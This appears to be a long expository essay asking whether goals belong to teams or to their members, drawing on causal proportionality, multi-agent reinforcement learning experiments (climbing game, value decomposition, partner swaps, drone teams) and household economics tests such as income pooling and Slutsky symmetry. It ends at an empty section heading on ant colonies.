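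List and Menzies argue that something can be enough for an effect without causing it. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that guarantees he won't get pregnant, but the pill makes no difference. They apply the same reasoning to an experiment that recorded neurons in monkeys about to reach for one of eight targets. A program that used average firing rates predicted the target 67.5 percent of the time. Many different sequences of firing give the same average, so on their view the exact sequence on one occasion was enough for the reach but didn't cause it, since another sequence with the same average would have led to the same reach.

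The same analysis works for a team. Suppose a pair pursues the shared payoff as a unit through a planner who sets both members' picks. After a payoff swap, the pair moves to (0, 0) by the next round. Without a common goal, it would have stayed at (1, 1). Whether the team's goal or the planner's orders made the difference depends on what would have happened without the planner.

| What the members would have done without the planner | Did the team's goal make a difference? | Did the planner's orders make a difference? |
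|---|---|---|
| Talked, and moved to (0, 0) in time | Yes | No |
| Stopped acting as a team, and stayed at (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Talked, but too slowly to move in time | No | Yes |

In the first row, then, a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one, which is the reverse of what Kim feared. In the second row, both levels are causes without contradiction, so the premise that only one can be is false. List and Menzies think higher-level causes in sciences like psychology usually resemble the first row. A team whose members depend on one another's habits is closer to the second row.

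### Objections to proportionality

Kim uses a stronger notion of causation, on which a cause must produce its effect and not merely make a difference to it. List and Menzies object that he never explains what producing an effect is. The review article *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that even if a higher-level cause is relevant, its defenders still have to explain why it is harmless for an effect to have sufficient causes at two levels. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger develops a rival account of proportionality and doubts that List and Menzies have refuted the exclusion principle for difference-making.

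The review also describes cases where proportionality seems to pick the wrong cause, and three of them have close parallels in teams.

The preference for general causes can go too far. Yablo's pigeon would also peck if somebody gave it food or tickled its chin, so the most general cause is a strange list that includes red cards, food and tickling. In the two-choice game, an observer could likewise explain two matching picks by "some goal or other that matching serves". That explanation covers more cases than the goal of a high payoff, but it is less useful for predicting what the pair will do after a swap.

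A factor that has no effect can also look like a cause because it varies with the real cause. A coin's size and shape determine the sound it makes when it hits the floor, but coins of different values differ in size and shape, so the sound also varies with the value. A company's mission statement could be related to its behavior in the same way. If managers rewrite the statement whenever the staff change course, it will closely match the company's behavior without influencing it.

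Backup causes create the opposite problem. Suzy breaks a window with a rock, but Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. Her throw caused the break but made no difference to whether it happened. Good teams have many such backups. If a second medic was ready to treat a patient, the first medic's work saved the patient but fails the test, while the team's effort passes. An observer who relied on proportionality would give the team too much credit and the medic too little.

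Woodward's later view gives proportionality a weaker role. As the review describes it, proportionality can permit an explanation in coarse terms without requiring one. This seems about right for teams. If the members' details make no further difference, an observer may describe the team as one agent, but she may also keep describing the members.

### Is the answer a fact about the system?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent always depends on the observer's choices. Under the definition they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. Judging each of these four conditions requires a choice, and the four choices together form a *reference frame*.

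| Condition | An example from Abel and colleagues | The choice an observer of a team has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A stick may or may not count as part of the person using it | Whether to study a member, the pair, or the pair with its training |
| Source of action | A wrecking ball, and not the wall it hits, is the source of the wall's fall | Whether a planner outside the game counts as part of the team |
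| Goal | A broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C could have the goal of 20 °C | Which goals are worth considering |
| Adaptation | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs may or may not count as adaptive | Whether it is enough to react to a partner's pick, or the policy itself must change |

For their claim about the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their procedure finds agents only relative to a choice of variables. Richens is a coauthor of both papers. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

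They concede that the boundary may seem different from the other conditions, since choosing it amounts to choosing which system to ask about. This matters here because the boundary separates the team from its members. If one observer asks about member 1 and another asks about the pair, both answers can be yes without the observers disagreeing.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) makes the problem look worse by showing mathematically that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of beliefs and wants, and usually many. The paper assumes an observer who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. She looks for an imagined environment, which stands for what the system believes, and a signal for success, which stands for what it wants. The two count as an interpretation if the system's behavior would give it the best chance of succeeding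 at least once in that environment.

They also show that a system's behavior is the only best behavior for some imagined environment exactly when it is deterministic. A policy that randomizes is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those is too, so it can't be the only one. For a deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment where any departure from it ends all hope of success. (If memory is limited, a randomizing policy can be the only best one, as with the absent-minded driver at the two exits.)

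By this construction, a pair that always plays (0, 0) counts as a team that believes any other outcome would be a permanent failure. Each member also counts as an agent with the same belief about its own pick. The two devices that always output 1 also have such goals at both levels. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues question whether behavior can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

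However, they doubt that such made-to-order beliefs would often help explain a real agent. Their framework has no way to rank interpretations, which they name as a limitation, and they suspect that studying agents with limited memory and computing power might provide one. They also leave interacting systems for future work, so the result doesn't yet compare a team with its members.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that a goal-directedness score measures how well a system fits the framework used to study it, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse could be looking for cheese but aware only of looking for something yellow. So reading the internal states of every member of a team might still not reveal the team's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study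 how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many agents, although they admit that a simulation may become outdated as people use the systems differently.

An answer that depends on the observer's frame can still be wrong, just as a measurement of speed can. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and someone who measures the passenger's speed relative to the track can get it wrong. Here the frame is the observer's choice of variables and interventions, and once she has chosen them, her predictions can fail. If she describes the pair as a team that knows the posted payoffs and wants the highest, she has to expect (0, 0) after a swap. If the pair stays at (1, 1), she was wrong about that goal in that frame, even though McGregor and colleagues could supply another goal that fits.

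In the pollution simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues used the same variables, the same form of utility function and the same kinds of taxes for all three voting rules. But the country model predicted well under VCG and median voting and badly under the random dictator. Since the frame was nearly the same each time, these differences came mostly from the voting rules, including the unpredictability of the dictator's lottery.

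The choice of frame remains open. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it, but an observer first has to know what she wants to predict. Someone about to replace a cook needs a model that covers changes to one member, while someone about to change the reward needs one that covers changes to the payoff. They could reach different conclusions about the same pair, and each could be right about their own experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this kind of practical use, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

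A claim depends less on the choice of frame if it holds across many frames. McGregor and colleagues show that it is easy to find some goal that fits a team, so finding one is weak evidence. Ruling out a whole class of goals is harder. Jørgensen and colleagues' result about members that never adapt rules out such a class, because it holds for every utility function an observer might try. But its conditions restrict how the observer may build the team model, so it still depends partly on the frame.

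## Teams trained on one reward

Designers often train a team by giving every member the same reward for something the whole team should achieve. Whether the trained team has that achievement as its goal also depends on the learning rule that turns the reward into policies. Under some common rules, teams settle on a combination of policies that a single decision-maker controlling the whole team would change.

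### The training process and the trained members

Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. At each step, a drone observes the relative positions of the 12 nearest uncollected sensors and the seven nearest other drones, then chooses a direction and a speed. It collects a sensor's data automatically when it comes within 20 meters. Every drone receives the same reward, which is 10 points for each sensor the team has just collected or, if the team collected none, a penalty equal to the fraction of sensors still left.

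Researchers call this kind of task a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*. It specifies the possible states of the world, what each member can observe and do, how everyone's actions together change the state, and one reward function. Each member acts on its own history of observations and actions. The objective is the expected total reward,

J(π) = E_π [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

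where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Nothing in this definition assigns part of the reward to a particular member.

The simplest way to train such a team is with *independent learners*. Each member runs its own learning algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. A widely used alternative is *centralized training with decentralized execution*. During training, a central program learns the value of the members' joint actions, using information that no single member has. After training, each member acts on its own observations. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

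The training process and the trained members are two different systems. The process receives the reward and can adjust every policy. The trained drones don't observe the reward, and they react to sensors and to each other with a frozen policy. Kenton and colleagues would count that policy as an agent only together with its training. So whether the process finds the team optimum is a separate question from how the trained drones respond when something changes.

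### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed that learners with a shared reward can fail to reach the team optimum. In its *climbing game*, two members each pick one of three options, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Member 2 picks A | Member 2 picks B | Member 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
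| Member 1 picks B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Member 1 picks C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The team optimum is (A, A), which gives a reward of 11. The outcome (B, B) gives only 7, but it is a person-by-person optimum because the reward falls to 6 or less if only one member switches.

An independent learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of how good each of its own options is. After picking a and receiving the payoff r, it makes the update

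Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where α sets the speed of learning. It picks options with higher estimates more often and experiments less as time goes on.

At first, both members pick nearly at random. Against a random partner, member 1's average reward is −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. Member 2's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so both members move towards C. Once member 1 mostly picks C, member 2 learns to pick B, which gives a reward of 6 instead of 5. Member 1 then learns to pick B as well, which raises the reward to 7, and the pair stays at (B, B). A would be worthwhile for member 1 only if member 2 picked A instead of B more than 77 percent of the time.

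This failure is called *relative overgeneralization*. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as learners preferring a worse equilibrium because their actions in it do better against arbitrary actions by the others. This doesn't happen in the two-choice game, because members who start by choosing at random learn to pick 1.

More information about the game doesn't necessarily help learners reach the best equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier also studied *joint-action learners*, which observe their partner's actions and learn the value of every combination. These learners can stay at a poor equilibrium even after learning that another combination has a higher value, because they judge each action by its average value given what their partner has tended to do. Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if their learning rate and exploration are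 reduced suitably, but it may not be the best one.

Centralized training can fail in the same way. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes the game with a central critic that can represent the payoff of every joint action, which is all the information needed to find the team optimum. The members' policies still shift away from that optimum, towards the third option. The algorithm updates each member using the critic's values for joint actions that actually occur, so the average again depends on the partner's current behavior. In expectation, the updates are the same as for independent learners.

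### Learning to be optimistic

Claus and Boutilier tried to fix this by making joint-action learners optimistic. In the simplest version, each learner values an option as if its partner will choose the best match for it. In the climbing game, A is then worth 11 to either member, more than B or C. The same first-mover reasoning made the two-choice pair fit a model with one agent.

It also has the same difficulty with ties. In another of their games, two outcomes pay 10, a safe outcome pays 2, and a pair whose members aim for different good outcomes gets −10. Optimistic learners did badly because they couldn't settle on the same good outcome. A version that also considered how likely the partner was to choose the matching action reached one of the good outcomes every time.

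Later algorithms also use optimism. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that its method reaches the team optimum in the climbing game with an optimistic update and settles on a worse outcome without it. The reward is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the learning rule. The climbing game is still used as a test, for example in *QSIM* (2026).

### Dividing the credit

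A member also learns little about its own contribution from a shared reward. Suppose one robot has learned to move 10 boxes an hour. A second robot could add 5 with practice, but while it learns, it gets in the way and the total falls to 8. The shared reward is higher when the second robot does nothing, so it may learn to do nothing and become what researchers call a *lazy agent*. The pair's score of 10 doesn't show that one robot is doing all the work.

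Working out how much each member contributed is called *credit assignment*. One method gives each member a *difference reward*,

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with member i's action replaced by a default),

where G is the shared reward and a is the joint action. Suppose a robot in a team of ten collects 4 boxes, but a teammate would have collected one of them anyway. If the default is to stand still, its difference reward is 3, however well the other nine do. The signal is much less noisy than the team's total.

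The subtracted term doesn't depend on what member i does, so when member i alone changes its action, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. Best responses and person-by-person optima therefore stay the same. Difference rewards can make members learn faster without making them choose as a team. A pair stuck at (B, B) in the climbing game would remain stuck, and the second robot would still learn that its early attempts lose the team 2 boxes.

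*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes two programs that steer a debate between language models, one by selecting peers and the other by generating behavior. Both train on the final accuracy, which the paper argues can't be meaningfully attributed to either program alone. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the goal belongs only to the pair. In the two-choice game, the payoff of 2 at (1, 1) has no natural division either, yet each member may be pursuing it separately.

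### Learned shares of the team's value

Another approach is to learn how the team's value depends on each member. *Value Decomposition Networks* (VDN), introduced in 2017, estimate the value of a joint action as a sum:

Q_team(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

Each Qᵢ also depends on what member i has observed. Training adjusts all the terms together so that their sum predicts the team's future reward. After training, each member picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. *QMIX* replaces the sum with a learned function that can depend on the state and never decreases when any Qᵢ increases. In both methods, if every member maximizes its own Qᵢ, the team maximizes Q_team.

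A member trained this way maximizes a learned share of the team's value, which can be very different from the shared reward. Its choices depend only on the differences between its options' values. In VDN, for example, adding 5 to all of member 1's values and subtracting 5 from all of member 2's leaves the team's value and everyone's choices unchanged.

If VDN is fitted to the two-choice game with all four outcomes equally common, each member's learned value for 1 is 0.5 higher than its value for 0, whatever its partner picks. In the real game, 0 is the better choice when the partner picks 0. The members choose (1, 1), but each acts as if it had a private preference for 1. Anyone who read Q₁ as member 1's utility function would miss that the payoff comes from matching.

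The climbing game gives a worse result. When all nine outcomes are equally common, the best-fitting sum assigns −9.2 to (A, A), which pays 11, and 8.8 to (C, C), which pays 5. The members therefore choose (C, C), which maximizes the team's estimated value, but the estimate is wrong. QMIX is more flexible, but it can't represent this game exactly either, because it requires each member to rank its own options the same way whatever the other member picks.

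*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar error in a related game with more agents. One way of splitting the value ranked the best joint action correctly, but another gave it a large negative value. The paper suggests that the second did so because a large error on one outcome reduced the total error on all the others.

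### One set of weights

Members often share weights as well as a reward. Under *parameter sharing*, every member runs a copy of the same network, and each member's experience updates all the copies. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a standard way to train large numbers of agents. Lamenza and colleagues use it for their drones.

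The copies can still behave differently because they make different observations. Designers may also add an identifier to each member's observations. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this so that members can take on different roles. Without identifiers, some joint policies are impossible. For example, if two identical copies see the same thing, choose between two options, and earn a reward only when their choices differ, they can do no better than choosing at random, which succeeds half the time. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) notes more generally that sharing can only reduce the range of joint policies available to a team.

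In a mechanized causal graph of a team like this, the shared weights have an arrow to every member's policy. Retraining the network on member 1's experience usually changes member 2 as well, so an experimenter can't retrain one member without changing the others, as she could with separate learners. She could give member 1 its own copy of the weights and retrain that, but she would then be studying a team with two sets of weights.

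An experimenter can override a trained member at run time by replacing its actions. The other members will react only according to their existing policies, and only if they can observe the change. This experiment shows how the trained members depend on each other during a game, but not what each would have learned with different partners.

Sharing weights can even stop a team at an outcome that separate members would leave. Suppose two copies without identifiers are at (C, C) in the climbing game. Member 2 would gain by moving to B alone, but the copies have to move together. If both start picking B with a small probability ε, the average payoff is

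5(1 − ε)² + 6ε(1 − ε) + 7ε² = 5 − 4ε + 6ε².

The payoff falls at first, because the gain when only member 2 picks B is smaller than the loss when only member 1 does. A learner that makes small improvements will therefore stay at 5. Neither a team that maximizes the payoff nor two best-responding members would stay there. With identifiers, the network could switch member 2 to B first and then raise the payoff to 7.

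A learner that could try large changes would do much better, because it would compare the rewards of 11, 7 and 5 for both copies picking the same option, and choose A. Sharing weights gives training a single policy to adjust, but whether it finds the team optimum still depends on how it searches.

Sharing also gives larger teams more weight in training, because each active drone adds its own experience at every step. A team of eight supplies eight times as much as a single drone. Lamenza and colleagues corrected for this by training on small teams more often. Single drones then succeeded 9.7 percentage points more often than they did with equal sampling of team sizes.

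### Swapping partners

After training, an experimenter can replace one member with another that learned the same task in a separate run. Researchers call the ability to work well with such a replacement *zero-shot coordination*.

In the original Overcooked game, how much a swap lowers the score depends on the kitchen. *OvercookedV2* reports scores for ten independently trained agents before and after a change to their training. After the change, the agents still practiced only with copies of themselves, but they started from situations that had come up in games between different agents.

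| Kitchen | Usual training, own partner | Usual training, new partner | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, a swap barely lowers performance even after ordinary training. In the other three, training from varied starts recovers much of the lost performance. Many of the failures must therefore have come from unfamiliar situations, such as a partner standing in an unexpected place, rather than from incompatible plans.

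A simpler game in the same paper isolates this problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Bob sees which light bulb comes on and has to name the animal, which he can always tell from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. But a Bob who practices with one Alice learns only about the buttons she uses, so he fails with an Alice who uses others. A Bob who practices with an Alice that presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every partner. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that a member's goal was tied to one partner, since the member may only lack experience.

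Varied starts are not enough in harder kitchens. On the layout where swapping partners cut the average score from 154 to −55, swapping still cut it from 156 to −17 with varied starts. Agents on this layout have to interpret each other's actions, so each pair's conventions still matter.

The card game Hanabi also depends on interpretation, because players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on each other's hints. A perfect score is 25. Chirra and colleagues compared how well several methods worked with four kinds of partner.

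| Training method | Own partner | Partner from another run | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Self-play guided by code from GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

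Extra randomness nearly eliminates the loss from swapping partners between runs, but it doesn't help with the human-like bots. The separate runs have probably learned similar conventions, so a newcomer from another run does what the old partner would have done. Passing the swap test is therefore weak evidence that a member can adapt to a partner. *Off-belief learning* limits what players infer from each other's past actions. This helps with bots trained on human games but hardly at all with the bot that follows human conventions.

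For the last method, Chirra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a written description of the conventions and had it write a policy as code. They then trained a network by self-play, rewarding it for agreeing with that code. The network played well with all four kinds of partner, which suggests that a shared convention can replace training together.

Some of the harder Overcooked kitchens require partners to form a convention during the game. In one of these kitchens, policies trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with the old partner and −30 with a new one, while policies that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote as code scored 231 and 218. Chirra and colleagues found that policies written by the coding models could signal a convention, notice when a partner departed from it, and form a new one. The code stays fixed during the game but includes rules for adjusting to a partner. These policies behave much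 more like agents with goals of their own than the self-play policies do.

The instructions also matter. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to maximize the score with their own partner, the more capable models produced policies with a larger gap between their scores with old and new partners. When asked instead for policies that would work with strangers, the more capable models produced ones that scored higher with new partners. A large gap may therefore reflect what the designers asked for more than what the members could have done.

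### Losing a member

Disabling a member tests whether the others can take over its work. Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy on teams of one to eight drones, without breakdowns. They then permanently disabled drones at random during missions, always leaving at least one working. The policy collected every sensor in time in 99.6 percent of missions without breakdowns and 99.66 percent at the higher of two breakdown rates. The average mission took about 31 seconds in both cases.

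A second policy was trained only on teams of five. When drones started to fail, its success rate dropped sharply, while the policy with varied training kept succeeding. Both had trained on the same shared reward, so the difference probably comes mostly from the team sizes they had practiced with. Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

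When a drone was disabled, it disappeared from the surviving drones' observations. Their policy already covered smaller teams, so they succeeded without retraining or consulting a planner. Their success is consistent with both a team that replans and separate drones that each do what is best given which drones are left.

Lee and colleagues disabled units on teams playing the combat game StarCraft II. With most of the training methods they compared, teams did much worse after losing one or two units. Their own method prepares units for such losses by repeatedly dividing the team into two groups during training. It hides the groups from each other and sometimes changes their actions to reduce one group's influence on the other. With one unit disabled, teams trained this way won 88.4 percent of battles in a scenario with eight marines and 88.7 percent in one with mixed units. In the mixed scenario,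 wounded units learned to move towards a medical unit that an attack had driven away, instead of waiting for it to return.

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) trains teams with an adversary that chooses when a member malfunctions. Final performance improved by up to 116.7 percent in StarCraft and 44.6 percent in a food-gathering game. Designers can thus train a team to be robust to a missing partner, but a shared reward alone doesn't guarantee this robustness.

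Training methods also differ in whether a lost member gets credit for rewards the team earns later. In the drone study, the learning target for a drone that fails stops at its last reward, while the survivors' targets include rewards that the smaller team may still earn. Under such a rule, a member has no reason to sacrifice itself for the team's later rewards. The MA-POCA algorithm instead gives members credit for team rewards that arrive after they are gone. Two teams could therefore receive exactly the same rewards but differ in how willing their members are to sacrifice themselves. The choice of rule didn't seem to matter for the drones, probably because their failures were random and no action could prevent them.

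### What each hypothesis predicts

The table applies two of the earlier hypotheses to trained teams: best-responding members and a team under a planner. As before, the planner learns about changes to the reward but not about changes to individual members.

| Intervention | Goal in the members only | Goal in the team only | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reward and retrain from the old policies | Each member switches only if it gains by switching alone | The team moves to the new optimum together | Independent learners can get stuck at a worse equilibrium |
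| Swap a partner | The remaining member adjusts to the newcomer | The score falls unless the newcomer follows the same plan | Often a large fall after ordinary self-play, but a small one after suitable training |
| Disable a member | The others do what is best without it | The others keep to their old parts | Depends on whether training prepared them for a loss |
| Add a private reward for one member | That member takes it if it outweighs the loss of shared reward | No change | Depends on how training uses the new reward, by calculation only |

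Members trained by ordinary self-play often fit the team-only column after a swap, because they keep playing roles that work only with their old partner. But they may have been trained as independent learners, each improving its own policy, which fits the members-only column when the reward changes. Both columns can therefore fit the same team, one describing the finished members and the other their training. So a failed swap doesn't prove that the team as a whole ever had the goal of a high score. For example, a pair at (B, B) in the climbing game may depend on each other completely without being at the team optimum.

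If the planner did receive information about the loss of a member, the experimenter could separate the hypotheses only by controlling what the remaining members can observe. If each drone's policy depends only on its own view of its teammates, hiding a breakdown from one surviving drone should change that drone's behavior but not directly affect what the others do. If a planner assigns all the work, the surviving drones should change their behavior together once the planner has the information.

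The private reward must also be interpreted carefully, because its effect depends on whether it enters the team's objective. Suppose a pair is at (A, A) in the climbing game, and member 1 will now receive an extra 20 for picking B. If member 1 is a separate learner, it would stay at A, since moving alone brings −30 + 20 = −10 instead of 11. A central learner that maximizes the sum of the two members' rewards would move both members to B, since it gets 22 at (A, A) but 7 + 7 + 20 = 34 at (B, B). A central learner that still trains only on the original shared reward would leave them at (A, A). The private reward can therefore change a unified team's behavior while leaving separate members' behavior unchanged, which is the reverse of the table's prediction for a team whose objective stays the same.

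## Choice tests on households and ant colonies

Nobody assigned a reward to a married couple or an ant colony, as designers do for a trained team, so researchers who study such groups often start by asking only whether any stable goal could have produced the group's choices. They can ask the same about the members and compare the answers.

In the method called *revealed preference*, someone who takes one thing when another was available shows that they like the first at least as much as the second. A set of choices passes the test if a single, unchanging utility function could have produced all of them.

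Suppose a household spends £12 a week on bread and fish. In the first week a loaf costs £1 and a fish £2, and the household buys two loaves and five fish. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys five loaves and two fish. Each week it could have bought the other week's basket for only £9, so no fixed utility function that favors having more can explain both purchases. Two people sharing the household could easily make these purchases if a fish lover did the shopping in the first week and a bread lover in the second. By Afriat's theorem, a record of purchases can fail to fit such a utility function only if it contains a reversal like this, either directly or through a chain of purchases.

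Two members who best-respond to each other in the two-choice game can fail the test as a team. If an experimenter holds one of them at 0 and then releases it, they stay at (0, 0) instead of returning to (1, 1), although all four outcomes are available again. A team that strictly preferred one of the two matches would make the same choice both times. Each member passes individually because it always matches its partner's choice.

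### The household as one chooser

Economists have traditionally treated a family as if it maximized one utility function, either because its members agree or because one of them decides. This is the *unitary model*. It implies *income pooling*, meaning that what the family buys depends on its total income, not on who receives it. If the government takes £10 a week from a husband and gives it to his wife, under this model the family should buy the same things as before.

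The unitary model also restricts how purchases respond to prices. Let xᵢ be the amount of good i that the household buys, pⱼ the price of good j, and m its total spending. The *Slutsky matrix* has the entries

Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ · ∂xᵢ/∂m.

The first term is the direct effect of j's price on purchases of i. The second adds the effect of giving the household enough extra money to still afford its old basket. For a single chooser, the matrix must be symmetric (Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ), because the money needed to keep one chooser equally well off depends only on the prices, not on the order in which they changed. If symmetry failed, an experimenter could raise and lower prices in a loop, compensate the household at every step, and find that it needed a different sum to be equally well off once prices returned to their original levels.

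Maya and Tom are a couple with £100 to spend, and every price is £1. Each controls £50. Maya spends half of hers on books and half on food, and Tom spends half of his on games and half on food. If the price of books rises 10 percent, the couple needs £2.50 more to buy the same 25 books. If they are given that amount and split it evenly, Tom gets £1.25 and buys 0.625 more games. If the price of games rises 10 percent instead, the same compensation gives Maya £1.25, and she buys 0.625 more books. The two effects are equal, so the couple passes the test.

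Now suppose they agree that Maya gets the whole £2.50 when the price of books rises, but they still split the money when the price of games rises. A rise in the price of books then has no effect on how many games Tom buys, while a rise in the price of games still adds 0.625 books. Symmetry fails even though neither partner's tastes have changed.

The *collective model* allows for this. Each partner has a utility function, and the only assumption about their bargaining is that it is efficient, so no other use of the money would make one better off without making the other worse off. Under standard conditions, such a couple acts as if it maximized

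μ·U₁ + (1 − μ)·U₂,

where the weight μ measures the first partner's influence. If μ never moved, this would be a single utility function and the couple would be a unitary household. But μ may depend on prices and on who earns what. Price j then affects purchases in an additional way, by shifting μ by some amount vⱼ, which in turn changes purchases of good i by uᵢ for each unit of μ. The Slutsky matrix becomes a symmetric matrix plus the products uᵢvⱼ. Since all the asymmetry has to come through the one number μ, the model still rules out many patterns of spending, though a researcher needs at least five goods to detect a violation.

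Anything that affects influence but not tastes must also work through μ. So if moving £10 a week to the wife changes spending on books twice as much as another source of influence does, it must also change spending on games twice as much.

### Singles and couples in Canada

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied these conditions to a series of Canadian surveys of household spending.

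| Condition | One-person households | Two-person households |
|---|---|---|
| Slutsky symmetry | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Income pooling | Does not apply | Rejected |
| Conditions of the collective model | Does not apply | None rejected |

This result is persuasive because the people who live alone passed the test. To estimate price effects from surveys, researchers have to assume a mathematical form for demand, and a bad assumption could produce asymmetry in anybody's spending. But it would probably have done so for the single people too, so the couples' failure more likely comes from there being two people in the household.

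The collective model's success is weaker evidence. Its conditions are looser than symmetry, so couples can satisfy them more easily. Failure to reject a model may also only mean the data were too noisy. Browning and Chiappori call the model a plausible and tractable next step. Tests on a French household survey also rejected the unitary model but not efficiency.

Some households appear to fail the efficiency condition too, which would make them neither a single chooser nor an efficient pair of choosers. In rural Burkina Faso, families used fertilizer, labor and other inputs less intensively on plots cultivated by women than on comparable plots cultivated by men. This is wasteful if each extra bag of fertilizer adds less to the harvest than the one before. Suppose a plot's harvest is the square root of the fertilizer it gets. Nine bags on his plot and one on hers yield 3 + 1 = 4, while five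 on each yield about 4.5. The couple could even out the fertilizer and share the larger harvest so that both gained.

### Moving child benefit to mothers

It is hard to interpret a difference in spending between couples where the wife earns more and couples where the husband does. A woman with a well-paid job may need more clothes for work, for example, and a unitary household would buy them. In a better test, something outside the family changes who receives the money.

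Britain provided one in the late 1970s. Policy Exchange's *Reforming the UK family tax and benefits system* (2009) describes the postwar system, in which married men received income tax allowances for their wives and children, and wives received a weekly Family Allowance. The new child benefit went to mothers and replaced the fathers' tax allowances for children, so a substantial sum moved from husbands' pay packets to their wives.

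Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used the Family Expenditure Survey to test whether spending changed too. They looked at clothing because the survey recorded men's, women's and children's clothes separately, which helps show who in the family benefits. If families pooled their income, the reform should not have changed the share spent on each. They found strong evidence that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's at the time of the reform.

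The timing weakens this evidence, because fashions and relative prices also changed in the late 1970s, and any trend towards women's clothes would look like an effect of the reform. Married couples without children provide a check, since they lived through the same years but received no child benefit. A later analysis of household-level data across a wide range of goods found that mothers and children gained at fathers' expense, with no similar shift among childless couples. The benefit's name might explain the shift towards children's clothes, if parents felt that money called child benefit was meant for children, but it would not explain the shift towards women's clothes.

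Neither result shows how the parents reached their decisions. Mothers may have gained influence in joint decisions, or each parent may have decided alone how to spend the money they received.

### Pooling without a common goal

A household that passes the pooling test may still contain two people who decide separately. *Distributional effects in household models* studies partners who do not cooperate. Each decides how much to pay towards goods they both enjoy, such as heating or a garden, taking the other's contribution as given. Its main result is that, in general, there is at most one such good to which both partners contribute. If there is one, small transfers between them have no effect.

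Suppose two partners have £90 between them, and each one's utility is their private spending multiplied by total spending on a shared good. Each partner then contributes until their private spending equals the shared total, or contributes nothing if the other's contribution is already at least as large as their own money.

| Incomes | Contributions | Shared good | Private spending |
|---|---|---|---|
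| 45 and 45 | 15 and 15 | 30 | 30 and 30 |
| 55 and 35 | 25 and 5 | 30 | 30 and 30 |
| 70 and 20 | 35 and 0 | 35 | 35 and 20 |

Moving £10 from one partner to the other, from the first row to the second, doesn't change what anybody consumes, as the unitary model predicts. But the partners are not acting as one, because both utilities would rise from 900 to 1,012.5 if each kept £22.50 and they put £45 into the shared good. They don't make this change for the same reason that the pair at (0, 0) stays there.

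Pooling fails in the last row, where one partner has stopped contributing. The same couple can therefore pass or fail depending on how unequal its incomes were at the time of the test. The paper concludes that it may not always matter which partner receives a benefit. It also finds that local pooling holds for couples who bargain, if they would fall back on this kind of non-cooperation. Failing a pooling test is therefore stronger evidence against a single household goal than passing is evidence for one.

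### Ant colonies and decoys

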